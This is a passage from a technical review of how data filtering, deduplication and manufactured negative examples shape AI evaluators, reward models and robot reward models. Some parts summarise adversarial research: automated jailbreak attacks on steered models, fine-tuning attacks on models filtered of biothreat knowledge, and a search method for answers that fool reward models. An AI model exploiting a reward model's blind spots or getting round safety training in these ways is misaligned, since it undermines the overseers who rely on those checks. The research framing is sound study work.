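Li and colleagues explain this with the geometry of a crowded space. A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature,

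*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)) or more. Their toy network had 12 features and 4 dimensions, which gives 0.43. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its entanglement was well above that of the others, and it fell towards theirs as the researchers added examples. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has met little of it would represent it along a direction that also stands for something else, and a classifier reading that direction would confuse the two.

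The total amount of text grew along with the 4chan share, so extra data could explain part of the gain in recognition. Longpre and colleagues' result makes that less likely, because their model improved when they removed the least toxic pages from its training data.

Li and colleagues also tested several ways of making the models' output less toxic after pretraining. One was a prompt asking for respectful output. Another was steering, which shifts the activity of the 30 heads with the best probes away from toxicity as the model generates text. They also used DPO, which trains a generator on preference pairs. In the table, toxicity is Perspective's score from 0 to 100 on continuations of two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

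| Treatment | C4 only: ToxiGen | C4 only: RTP | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
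| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model with 4chan in its training data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after any of the treatments. Comparing the two under strong steering overstates its advantage, though, because that strength did far more damage to its predictions (3.23 against 2.88). It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, since these did about the same damage. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering or DPO, it was clearly less toxic on both.

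Recognition of toxicity kept improving up to 25% 4chan data, while the steered models were least toxic at about 10%. A developer would therefore include less 4chan data in a corpus for a chatbot than in one for a toxicity classifier. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to force harmful answers. With strong steering, 92 of 200 attacks succeeded on the clean model and 77 on the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

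### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues make a broader case against filtering, unrelated to toxicity. They took a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. They then trained models of various sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, repeating the data for as long as it helped. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss. For a model with 15 million parameters, it never gave a lower loss than the four milder filters.

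Even deliberately added junk did little harm to the larger models. The researchers added documents with their words in random order, up to eight times as much as the original text. After enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these mixtures than with the original text alone. Shuffled documents still keep some related words close together, such as "France" and "Paris" in a sentence about the capital of France.

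They offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. Suppose the data mixes several unrelated tasks, some useful and some not, and the model is a matrix of rank *r*, so it can hold *r* independent patterns. Its lowest possible error is the unavoidable noise plus the sum of σ*ⱼ*² over all *j* greater than *r*, where σ*ⱼ* measures the strength of the *j*th strongest pattern. A small model has to leave some patterns out, so junk can take up space that useful text needs. Once *r* is large enough, the sum is zero and the junk adds no error. This resembles Li and colleagues' account of crowding and suggests that crowding of a rare concept might do less harm in a larger model, though neither paper tests this.

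Part of the result comes from scarcity, because DCLM-Baseline leaves only about 14 million tokens of the sample and a large model soon exhausts them. For all of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would beat RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered corpus, only when training uses about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. Below that point, filtering reduces the compute needed, and at small scale the unfiltered text was the worst of the six choices.

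Loss is also a poor guide to how well a model can evaluate text. It is the average of −log *p* over the tokens of a test text, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The test texts were C4, a collection of educational web pages, and a set of synthetic textbook-style documents. A model can predict such text well without being able to tell a hateful use of a slur from a reclaimed one, or a sound argument from a faulty one. Averaging also hides local damage. The advantage from shuffled documents disappeared when the researchers looked only at the first token of each text, where the model has no evidence yet of whether the words are in order.

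Keeping all web text does not guarantee a good supply of errors either. Mohri and colleagues had a language model check Common Crawl pages against exam questions with known answers. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. That balance is good for training a generator, but it would give an evaluator of factual claims few mistakes to learn from, even in unfiltered text.

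### Removing dangerous knowledge

The strongest case for filtering concerns facts that a developer doesn't want a model to know at all. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), describes 6.9-billion-parameter models trained without text related to biological threats. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 specialist documents. Any page with at least two of these terms was either discarded or passed to a classifier for further review. The strict version discarded about 8% of pretraining documents. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

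The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed topics and about as well as before on everything else. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and earlier safeguards failed after at most a few hundred steps of such training. The filtering remained effective through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the removed material.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a reason why this filter works so well when toxicity filters give mixed results. In their view, toxicity is a tendency that a model can pick up from scattered hints and express without precise knowledge, while knowledge of how to alter a virus consists of exact facts from a small number of documents. They offer this as a hypothesis, and it fits the evidence so far.

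Removing dangerous knowledge from a model can also make it a worse evaluator, because a model that doesn't know which laboratory step is dangerous may not notice it in someone else's answer. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test their models as evaluators, but they found that the filtered models answered questions about a relevant abstract well when it was in the prompt. They count this as a weakness, since an attacker could supply the text. A lab could also give a trusted evaluator the reference material that its base model lacks.

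A model may also still recognise a subject after filtering has removed much of its knowledge of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous text. They filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, so a page could lose its medical sentences and keep the rest. Their largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, and answered patients' questions correctly a tenth as often as an unfiltered model. Yet the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. To refuse, a model only has to notice that a question is medical. The exam results suggest that the filtered models would do poorly at judging whether an answer is right, because that takes medical knowledge.

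### Harmless text that filters remove

Filters remove good text as well as bad, and some groups lose more of it than others. Wang and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 in which removing toxic text from training data also removed text in dialects and mentions of minorities. Word lists are especially imprecise because the same word can be an insult, a medical term or a name that people use for themselves.

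In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters, two word lists and two classifiers, on sentences from Common Crawl. They calculated rates within the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the figures are much higher than they would be for ordinary text. A list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. But a list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of other people, because it has few words aimed at transgender people.

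Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged, including one describing how a doctor examines a wart. The researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and only two people read them, so the figure isn't an error rate for filters in general. The filters also let abuse through. A separate safety model classified 2,948 sentences as toxic or demeaning that none of the filters had flagged.

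This filtering is likely to make an evaluator reject harmless text. A model that has rarely seen a word in friendly or neutral use has fewer examples to counter its use as an insult, and a classifier built on that model may treat the word itself as offensive. Stranisci and colleagues found the same bias in three guardrails, which are evaluators that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Meta's Llama-Guard, for example, flagged 38.1% of the transgender mentions and 21.5% of the others. But nobody varied the guardrails' pretraining data, so the bias could have come from their developers' labels instead.

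Leaving toxic text in also harms the same groups. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) deleted the 3.4% of sentences in a small training corpus that were toxic or hateful. The resulting model was markedly less biased and performed slightly worse. Deleting as many harmless sentences hurt performance equally but didn't reduce bias as much, so removing the toxicity reduced bias further, while the loss of text explains the worse performance. The paper measured the bias of the language model itself. A classifier built on that model might still reject harmless sentences about the people the deletion was meant to protect.

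## Deduplication and failures that closely resemble successes

Deduplication removes items that closely resemble others in the dataset, whether they are good or bad, unlike a toxicity filter, which removes pages for what they contain. This is a problem for evaluators because a near miss is almost a copy of a success, so a tool that looks for near-copies may keep only one of the two.

### Exact matching

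To remove exact copies, a program computes a hash of each item (a short code that is the same for identical text) and keeps one item per hash. This step removed 66% of documents from the web data for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model.

A single changed character gives a different hash, so exact matching never merges a bug with its fix. It also misses copies with trivial differences. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined DiverseVul, a dataset of insecure code that its developers had already deduplicated by hash. About 3.3% of the vulnerable functions in the test set still had a copy in the training set, mainly because differences in spacing gave the copies different hashes. For their own dataset, PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues strip spaces, tabs and line breaks before hashing. This is mostly safe in C and C++, the languages PrimeVul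 covers, but in Python a wrongly indented line can be the whole bug, and stripping the spaces would make the buggy and fixed versions identical.

### MinHash

MinHash finds near-copies by the short runs of words they share. It cuts each document into overlapping windows of, say, five words. The Jaccard similarity of two documents with window sets *A* and *B* is

*s* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of windows they share divided by the number of different windows in the two together.

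Comparing every pair of documents in a web corpus would take far too long, so the program makes a short signature for each document. It applies a hash function to every window in the document and keeps only the smallest result, then repeats this with other hash functions. For any one function, the smallest result across both documents is equally likely to come from any window in the union. The two documents get the same value if they share that window, which happens with probability *s*.

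The program then divides the signature into *b* buckets of *r* values each, and treats two documents as duplicates if all *r* values agree in at least one bucket. One bucket matches with probability *s*^*r*, and all *b* fail to match with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The probability of a match is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents these settings for a 15-trillion-token web corpus. It uses five-word windows and 112 hash functions, with *r* = 8 and *b* = 14. Two documents with a similarity of 0.70 match 56% of the time, and the rate rises to 77% at 0.75, 92% at 0.80 and 98.8% at 0.85.

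### A one-token bug

Two functions of 100 tokens each might loop over a list of *n* items, counting from zero, and differ only in when they stop. One continues while *i* < *n*. The other continues while *i* <= *n*, so it reads one item past the end of the list, a classic security flaw.

Each function has 96 five-token windows, assumed to be all different from one another. The changed token is in the middle, so it appears in five of them. The functions share the other 91, so together they have 91 + 5 + 5 = 101 different windows and a similarity of 91/101, or 0.90. With FineWeb's settings, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − 0.90⁸)¹⁴, about 99.97%.

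The risk of merging a wrong solution with a correct one grows with length, because one wrong token is a smaller part of a longer solution. A 20-token function with one token changed in the middle would match the original only about 8% of the time, compared with 98% for a 60-token function. Long solutions with a single mistake are the most likely to be merged, and they may also be the hardest for an evaluator to judge.

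Stricter deduplication tools don't prevent this. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses 450 buckets of 20 hashes, which makes the similarity cut-off sharper but still leaves it well below 0.90. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) also requires an edit similarity above 0.8, but two texts that differ by one token in 100 have an edit similarity of about 0.99 and pass this check.

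FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster of duplicates. If a cluster contains one correct version and one buggy version, each has an even chance of surviving. If it contains nine correct copies and one buggy one, the buggy one survives one time in ten. Two documents that don't match each other can still end up in the same cluster if both match a third.

The example suits a collection of functions or solutions better than FineWeb, which probably contains little code. FineWeb's deduplication also compares whole pages, so two long pages with different text around the loop wouldn't match. If a programmer posts the broken loop on a forum and someone replies with the fix, both versions stay together in one document.

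### Similarity of learned embeddings

*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) looks for items with the same meaning rather than the same words. A pretrained network turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items. The program groups the embeddings into thousands of clusters and computes the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster. This similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Pairs that score at least 1 − ε count as duplicates, where ε sets how much duplicates may differ. The program keeps only the item in each group of duplicates that is least similar to the cluster's centre.

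On LAION, a collection of captioned web images, this removed half the data and lowered image recognition accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing images at random lowered accuracy much more. But the method compares images and ignores their captions. If one photo appears twice, captioned "a cup on a saucer" and "a cup beside a saucer", one caption is wrong, and a model that has to judge captions would benefit from seeing both. An image recognition test doesn't require that distinction because its categories are broad.

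The same problem occurs with code. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness in Program Repair* (2020) found that buggy and corrected code had very similar embeddings in a set of about 36,000 patches. Videos of successful and failed robot attempts may also have similar embeddings, since a cup that tips in the last half-second changes only a few frames. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) removed about 30% of its training video through deduplication, keeping the highest-resolution copy. Choosing by resolution makes sense for training a model to generate video, but the choice doesn't depend on how an attempt ended.

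*CuraWeb* (2026) replaces the fixed threshold with a weighted vote for similarities between 0.90 and 1.00, because a hard cut-off in that range deletes too much. The vote is meant to save useful technical documents, so it would only accidentally keep a failure that closely resembles a success.

### Losing the contrast

When deduplication deletes one version of the loop, the evaluator loses the comparison that isolates the bug. Only the changed token can explain why one version is labeled good and the other bad. Without the correct version, the variable names, the length or the programmer's style would explain the bad label equally well. Deleting either version removes the comparison, so losing a success can also harm an evaluator.

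The evaluator can still learn about loop bounds from other functions, just as a reward model can learn about drug doses from many separate preference pairs. One experiment partly shows how much the close pairs add.

In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained CodeBERT, a small code model, to detect vulnerable functions in BigVul, a public collection built from security fixes. For 98% of the vulnerable functions, the training data also contained the fixed version, labelled harmless. The researchers deleted all the fixed versions, retrained the model, and checked how often it scored the vulnerable version higher than the fixed one in 1,222 test pairs.

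| Training data | Pairs in the right order | F1 | AUROC, functions of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| With fixed versions | 60.2% | 0.572 | 0.890 |
| Without fixed versions | 47.8% | 0.572 | 0.885 |

F1, which combines failure recall with the share of alarms that are correct, didn't change, but accuracy at ordering pairs fell to slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who looked only at the usual scores would have concluded that the fixed versions were redundant.

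The experiment only imitates deduplication. A real tool would delete the vulnerable version in some pairs and would miss pairs with extensive edits. The experiment also lacked a control that deleted the same number of unrelated harmless functions, and each result comes from a single training run. The drop is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test pairs, but a second run could have given a somewhat different figure.

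It is also unclear what the model had learned from the fixed versions. Fixes usually add code, and detectors tend to score longer functions as more dangerous. In a separate test on PrimeVul, Bian and colleagues padded the vulnerable versions with harmless comments until they were longer than the fixed ones. The share of these pairs that four detectors put in the right order rose from 12–28% to 59–91%. So the model may have learned from the fixed versions in BigVul that extra checks are harmless, rather than what a vulnerability looks like. But deleting the fixed versions didn't strengthen the overall link between length and score, so length probably isn't the full explanation.

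Keeping the pairs in the training data is not enough to teach a detector to tell them apart. PrimeVul removes only exact copies, and 78% of its vulnerable training functions come with their fixes, yet CodeBERT trained on it scored the vulnerable version above the fixed one in only 41.9% of test pairs. Ding and colleagues found that StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, labelled both versions correctly in 2.3% of pairs and called both harmless in 88.3%. Bian and colleagues raised the share of correctly ordered pairs to 59.4% by adding a training penalty for scoring the fixed version higher and by changing the model to read whole functions and rely less on length. A heavier penalty raised the share to 64.3% but made the detector worse at telling unrelated functions apart.

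### Losing the frequency

Deduplication also deletes the record of how often each failure occurs. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 attempts. The 900 correct ones all differ, but 80 of the 100 failures are copies of one buggy output and the other 20 are distinct. Removing exact duplicates leaves 900 successes and 21 failures, so an evaluator trained on these data would start from a failure rate of about 2.3% instead of 10%.

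The effect on a test set can be worse. If the evaluator misses the common bug but catches 15 of the other 20 failures, its failure recall is 15% on the original attempts and 71% on the deduplicated ones.

Deduplication can also make failures look more common than they are, if correct answers are more alike than wrong ones. Something similar happened when Penedo and colleagues deduplicated 96 snapshots of the web against one another, starting with the newest. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text. For one snapshot from 2013, a generator trained on the surviving text was worse than one trained on the deleted text, because the surviving text included more adverts and lists of keywords. The researchers got better results by deduplicating each snapshot separately.

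Deduplication sometimes removes almost all the failures. For *SolarFCD*, Ijaz, Khan and colleagues (2026) merged three collections of solar-panel images to train fault classifiers, then removed near-copies using a hash of each image's overall appearance. This deleted 11% of the images of clean panels, but 288 of 350 thermal images of cracks and all 350 of hotspots. Normal deduplication keeps one image from each group of near-copies, so the hotspot images must have matched images with other labels. Thermal images of panels look alike, and the small bright patch that distinguishes a hotspot may barely affect the hash.

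Ijaz and colleagues then made 703 altered copies of the 97 remaining images of electrical faults by flipping, rotating and brightening them. They split the data into training and test sets afterwards, so versions of the same photograph could end up in both. The best classifier's F1 of 0.89 on electrical faults is therefore probably too high, and it doesn't measure how well the classifier detects hotspots.

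### Deduplicating without either loss

A lab can keep the contrast between a failure and a similar success by treating each labelled comparison as one item when it deduplicates. *Skywork-Reward-V2* deletes a preference pair only if the conversation, the chosen answer and the rejected answer all match another pair's. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a data-preparation tool, does the same for preference pairs, and for reinforcement learning it hashes a prompt together with all the responses to it.

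Near-duplicate matching on the combined text is riskier. When two annotators disagree, one chooses the answer the other rejected, so their records contain almost the same windows of text in a different order. MinHash ignores that order, so deduplication would probably delete one of the votes.

Another option is to deduplicate failures and successes separately, which keeps both loops. This can still treat two different bugs in the same function as duplicates. It also keeps identical items with opposite labels, which a person should check because one label is probably wrong.

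Neither method preserves frequency unless the lab also stores a count. *FineWeb2* (2025) records the size of each cluster and uses it to decide how often to repeat the surviving document in training. *SoftDedup* (2024) keeps all the text but gives common text less weight. To train an evaluator, the lab has to count each label separately, since a cluster of ten could contain one buggy version or nine.

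### Memorisation and leakage

One benefit of deduplication for an evaluator is less memorisation. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* found that generators trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) later confirmed the reduction but notes that no method catches every copy. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found only a slight decrease, perhaps because its models went through the deduplicated data one and a half times. Evaluators should benefit too, since memorising a wrong solution's label doesn't teach them why it is wrong, but these studies measured only generators.

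The evidence on leakage from training into test data is more direct. Ding and colleagues found that up to 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in existing test sets had exact copies in the training set. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) found that removing such overlap lowered detectors' overall scores on every dataset except BigVul. Leakage also occurs in preference data. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) had to drop 2,245 of 24,806 held-out pairs, about 9%, because their prompts appeared elsewhere in the data.

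With near misses, overlap between the training and test sets could *lower* an evaluator's score. If the buggy loop is in the training set and its fix is in the test set, an evaluator that memorised the buggy version may reject the fix. Bian and colleagues keep both versions on the same side of the split, which prevents leakage between them without deleting either.

### An experiment that would settle it

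No published experiment appears to vary only deduplication and measure how well an evaluator detects errors in code, text or robot data. The claim that deduplication harms error detection therefore rests on argument, with partial support from Bian and colleagues' result.

PrimeVul would suit a direct test because it contains matched pairs. Researchers could train the same detector on four versions of its training set: one with only exact copies removed, one with MinHash applied to everything, one with MinHash applied within each class, and one with random deletions. The random version should lose as many vulnerable and as many harmless functions as the second version, so that any difference between their results comes from which functions were removed rather than how many. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026) uses this kind of control for face recognition, comparing the removal of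 duplicate images with matched random removal.

Each version would need several training runs and the same test set of pairs from unfamiliar projects. If losing the contrast matters, the detector trained after MinHash deduplication of the whole dataset should order fewer pairs correctly than the detectors trained after random deletion or within-class deduplication, even if their F1 scores are similar. To measure the effect of losing frequency, researchers could train a fifth detector with each surviving function weighted by its original count, then compare the detectors' calibration on data that has not been deduplicated.

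## Making negative examples out of successes

A lab that has kept only its successes can alter or relabel them to make negative examples. It doesn't have to film a dropped cup or wait for a language model to write a particular bug. The dataset then contains both the original and the altered example, which gives the evaluator the kind of close comparison that deduplication tends to remove.

Altering a successful example to create a negative one works only if the change turns it into a failure. Otherwise, the evaluator learns to reject good work. If the change leaves a visible trace, the evaluator can also learn to recognise the trace and ignore the fault.

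### Changing the instruction or cutting the video short

Lee and colleagues built much of RoboReward's training set from successful recordings in Open X-Embodiment. A vision-language model describes each recording in detail, and language models then write other instructions that the robot's actions fulfil only partly or not at all. If the robot put a pepper in a pot on the stove, the recording gets partial credit for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did move the pepper, and the lowest grade for an instruction to clean the pot.

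The researchers also cut successful videos short at an early, middle or late point and keep the original instruction. A video that ends as the gripper lifts the cup shows some progress towards putting it on the saucer, but not the completed task.

A vision-language model then checks every altered example and keeps it only if the instruction makes sense for the scene and the grade fits the five-point scale. Clipped videos need this check because a late cut may remove only the arm's retreat, so the video still shows a finished task. For the test set, people also checked each grade against the video, and the researchers dropped every example that failed this check.

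In three simulated tasks, policies learned faster from a reward model that predicted partial progress on a scale than from one that predicted only success or failure.

### Results on natural failures

To measure what the altered examples contribute, Lee and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on three versions of the data. The table shows the average distance between the predicted grade and the true one, so lower is better. The first row shows the model before this training. The last column covers only RoboArena, where the failures occurred naturally as robot policies attempted tasks, and people graded the attempts.

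| Training data | Whole test | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any manufactured negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Manufactured negatives made a large difference on the whole test but none on RoboArena, where the model trained without them had a slightly lower error than the others.

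The rest of the test was largely built by the same methods as the training data. It comes from Open X-Embodiment, and Lee and colleagues gave every original demonstration there the top grade, so all the failures in that part are relabelled or clipped successes. People checked the grades, so they should be right, but the failures are still not natural ones. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 test episodes, but the overall score averages over groups of recordings, and judging from the published scores, RoboArena's weight is only about 5%.

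Without manufactured negatives, the trained model did much worse on the whole test than the model it started from. One likely reason is that every training video from outside RoboArena then had a grade of 5. RoboArena uses a single robot platform, so a model could reduce its training error by giving a 5 to any video of another robot. The figure of 1.450 may therefore reflect the harm of training on successes alone more than the value of the altered examples. Training on the full data reduced the error by 0.187 compared with the starting model, and relabelling without clipping didn't reduce it at all.

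The ablation also doesn't test whether manufactured negatives can *replace* natural ones, the question that matters most to a lab with no recorded failures. All three versions trained on RoboArena's natural failures, which may have taught the model most of what it needed for the RoboArena part of the test. To answer the question, the researchers would have to train a version without RoboArena and test it there.

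### RoboReward as a teacher for real robots

Lee and colleagues then used the larger, 8-billion-parameter version to train a real robot arm on two tasks. They compared it with a person who rewarded each success and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
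| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

A robot can therefore learn from a reward model trained largely on manufactured failures. The experiment doesn't show how much those failures contributed, because no policy was trained using a reward model that had learned without them.

Training on RoboReward can also reinforce opening the wrong drawer, a failure that relabelled instructions might be expected to prevent. In the simulated drawer task, Luo and colleagues found that this training raised successes by 5.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 11.6, the same pattern as with Robometer. It is much easier to see that a robot isn't cleaning a pot than to see that it opened the drawer above the one named.

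### Playing a success backwards

Clipping a successful video can make the robot appear to stop too soon, but it can't show the robot making progress and then losing it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, imitate this second kind of failure by playing part of a success backwards. They pick a random frame *i* in a successful video, delete everything after it, and append the previous *k* frames in reverse order. If frame *i* shows the gripper closing on a cup, the new video looks as though the robot took hold of the cup and then let go.

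The labels can be computed without an annotator. Up to frame *i*, the target for frame *t* is the usual *t*/*T*. The target for the *j*th reversed frame is (*i* − *j*)/*T*. In an eight-frame video that plays in reverse for three frames after the fifth, the targets rise from 0.125 to 0.625 and then fall to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.25. Zhang and colleagues also pair instructions with unrelated videos and set every target to zero.

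Nobody checks the reversed videos, and some are physically impossible, such as those in which a dropped object flies back up into the gripper. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does no harm because the model will never have to score such a scene in use. Their argument addresses wrong scores for impossible scenes, but not what the model learns from training on them. In a reversed video, the arm retraces its path exactly, while a robot that drops a cup often carries on as if it were still holding it.

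Zhang and colleagues tested the method on natural failures, though only in simulation. They trained policies on 17 tasks that the reward model had not seen, and collected failures, near-successes and successes from different stages of training. They measured how well the model's average rewards ranked the three groups, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect ranking in every task. ReWiND scored 0.82 with reversed videos and 0.56 without them. Both versions tracked progress perfectly in the demonstrations they had trained on, so a test on such successes would not have shown the difference.

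This is better evidence for manufactured negatives than RoboReward's result on the whole test, because the test failures here are not reversed videos. But the test is small, with six videos per task, and other changes had effects of similar size. Removing the extra wordings of the instructions, for example, lowered the score to 0.62.

On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with ReWiND's rewards raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%. With an older reward model, VLC, the rate went from 8% to 10%. A person told the system when the robot had succeeded, so the learned reward didn't have to recognise success by itself.

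### Editing plans and actions

Reversed and relabelled videos contain no new footage. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) goes further by changing what the robot does, at least in simulation. Its evaluator checks both the plan for a task and each step of its execution.

A language model spoils a successful plan by changing one object, target or state. A simple rule can also spoil a plan by deleting a step, swapping the order of steps or inserting a contradictory one. After a swap, a plan for putting a cup away might call for closing the cupboard before the cup is inside. In simulation, the program spoils a step by leaving the gripper open, moving its grasp off target, or making it handle the wrong object or leave the right one in the wrong place.

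For real recordings, the researchers change the instruction or replace the final picture with the first one so that nothing seems to have happened. They considered editing the images to show a failure, but judged current image generators too unreliable about physics. They also make extra successes by swapping the first and last pictures, so that a recording of a drawer being opened correctly illustrates "close drawer".

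To check that the mixture of failures was realistic, Pacaud and colleagues ran a robot policy on 92 simulated tasks and classified three of its failures on each task by hand. The failure types occurred in similar proportions in the manufactured data. But failures of the same type can look different. When a program moves a gripper's target by two centimetres, the gripper misses once, while a policy may miss, pause and try again.

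Training on the manufactured failures and an equal share of successes also improved an existing model, Cosmos-Reason2. The table gives its accuracy before and after this training, which is a cleaner comparison than Guardian's scores against other systems.

| Test | Where the failures came from | Examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail, execution | A person steering the arm | 153 | 78% | 82% |
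| UR5-Fail, execution | A policy acting by itself | 140 | 59% | 65% |
| RoboVQA, execution | Recordings of robots and people | 357 | 76% | 77% |
| RoboFail, planning | Written by hand | 30 | 53% | 70% |
| UR5-Fail, planning | Guardian's own method | 140 | 67% | 83% |

The gains on execution are small, and the six-point gain on the policy's own failures amounts to about eight examples. The gains on planning are much larger, but one of the two planning tests has only 30 examples, and the other contains failures made in the same way as the training data. Guardian itself, which started from a different model, correctly judged 77% of the policy's attempts, the same as GPT-4o.

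### Bugs that people put in on purpose

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential use of this idea for code. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes comments pointing out errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, and used the reward model to train the critic.

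The contractors also had to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably harder to find. It selects for informative negative examples, because a critic learns little from a bug it already catches every time.

Critics trained without the altered code did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs, as scored by GPT-4 rather than people. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the altered code helped by improving the labels, since contractors agreed less about critiques when the code had no known bug. If so, an inserted bug can be useful even if it doesn't resemble a natural one, because the people ranking critiques can check them against a known bug.

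The inserted bugs were more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to find. Part of this gap exists because OpenAI used only natural bugs that an earlier reviewer had already caught. On code with natural errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time.

In OpenAI's later post *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. Their newer reviewer can read the whole codebase and run the code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, even before any special training. Some bugs can't be detected from the changed lines alone, and no number of negative examples can teach an evaluator to find them if it sees only those lines.

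### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

CriticGPT's contractors looked for bugs that a critic would miss. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, automate that search for reward models, in a method called REFORM. To find bad answers that the reward model likes, they first train a generator on preference data with the labels swapped, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each position the program considers the generator's most likely next tokens and picks the one that maximises

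*r*(*x*, *y*₁…*y*ᵢ) + α log π⁻(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ᵢ₋₁).

Here *r* is the reward model's score for the prompt *x* and the answer so far, π⁻ is the generator trained on swapped labels, and α sets the weight on fluency. The program keeps the finished answer if it scores higher than the good answer in the original pair. An opposite search starts from an ordinary generator and looks for good answers with low scores.

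The method's weak point is that its labels come from the generator. A generator trained to write bad answers will sometimes write a good one. The reward model will correctly score that answer highly, and because the search selects for high scores, it is especially likely to pick the answer and record it as bad. Pathmanathan and Huang had GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 judge how often the answers kept their intended quality, but they added the answers to the training data without another check. They suggest that a lab could have people label the answers first.

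They searched for variants of only the 5% of preference pairs that the reward model was most confident about. Each pair can yield a bad answer and a good one, so the dataset grew by about 10%, from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs for Anthropic's HH data. The retrained reward model performed better, on average, when another language model padded the test answers, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. It did slightly worse when the harmful words were in capitals. None of these alterations came from the search that produced the training examples, so the improvement isn't only due to training on the alterations used in the test.

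Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on the HH data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each test set has 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs, which could be chance.

The search was better than simpler methods, such as random edits, at finding good answers with low scores, but no better at finding bad answers with high scores. REFORM is therefore more promising against false rejection than against false acceptance.

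### Judges that accept nearly empty answers

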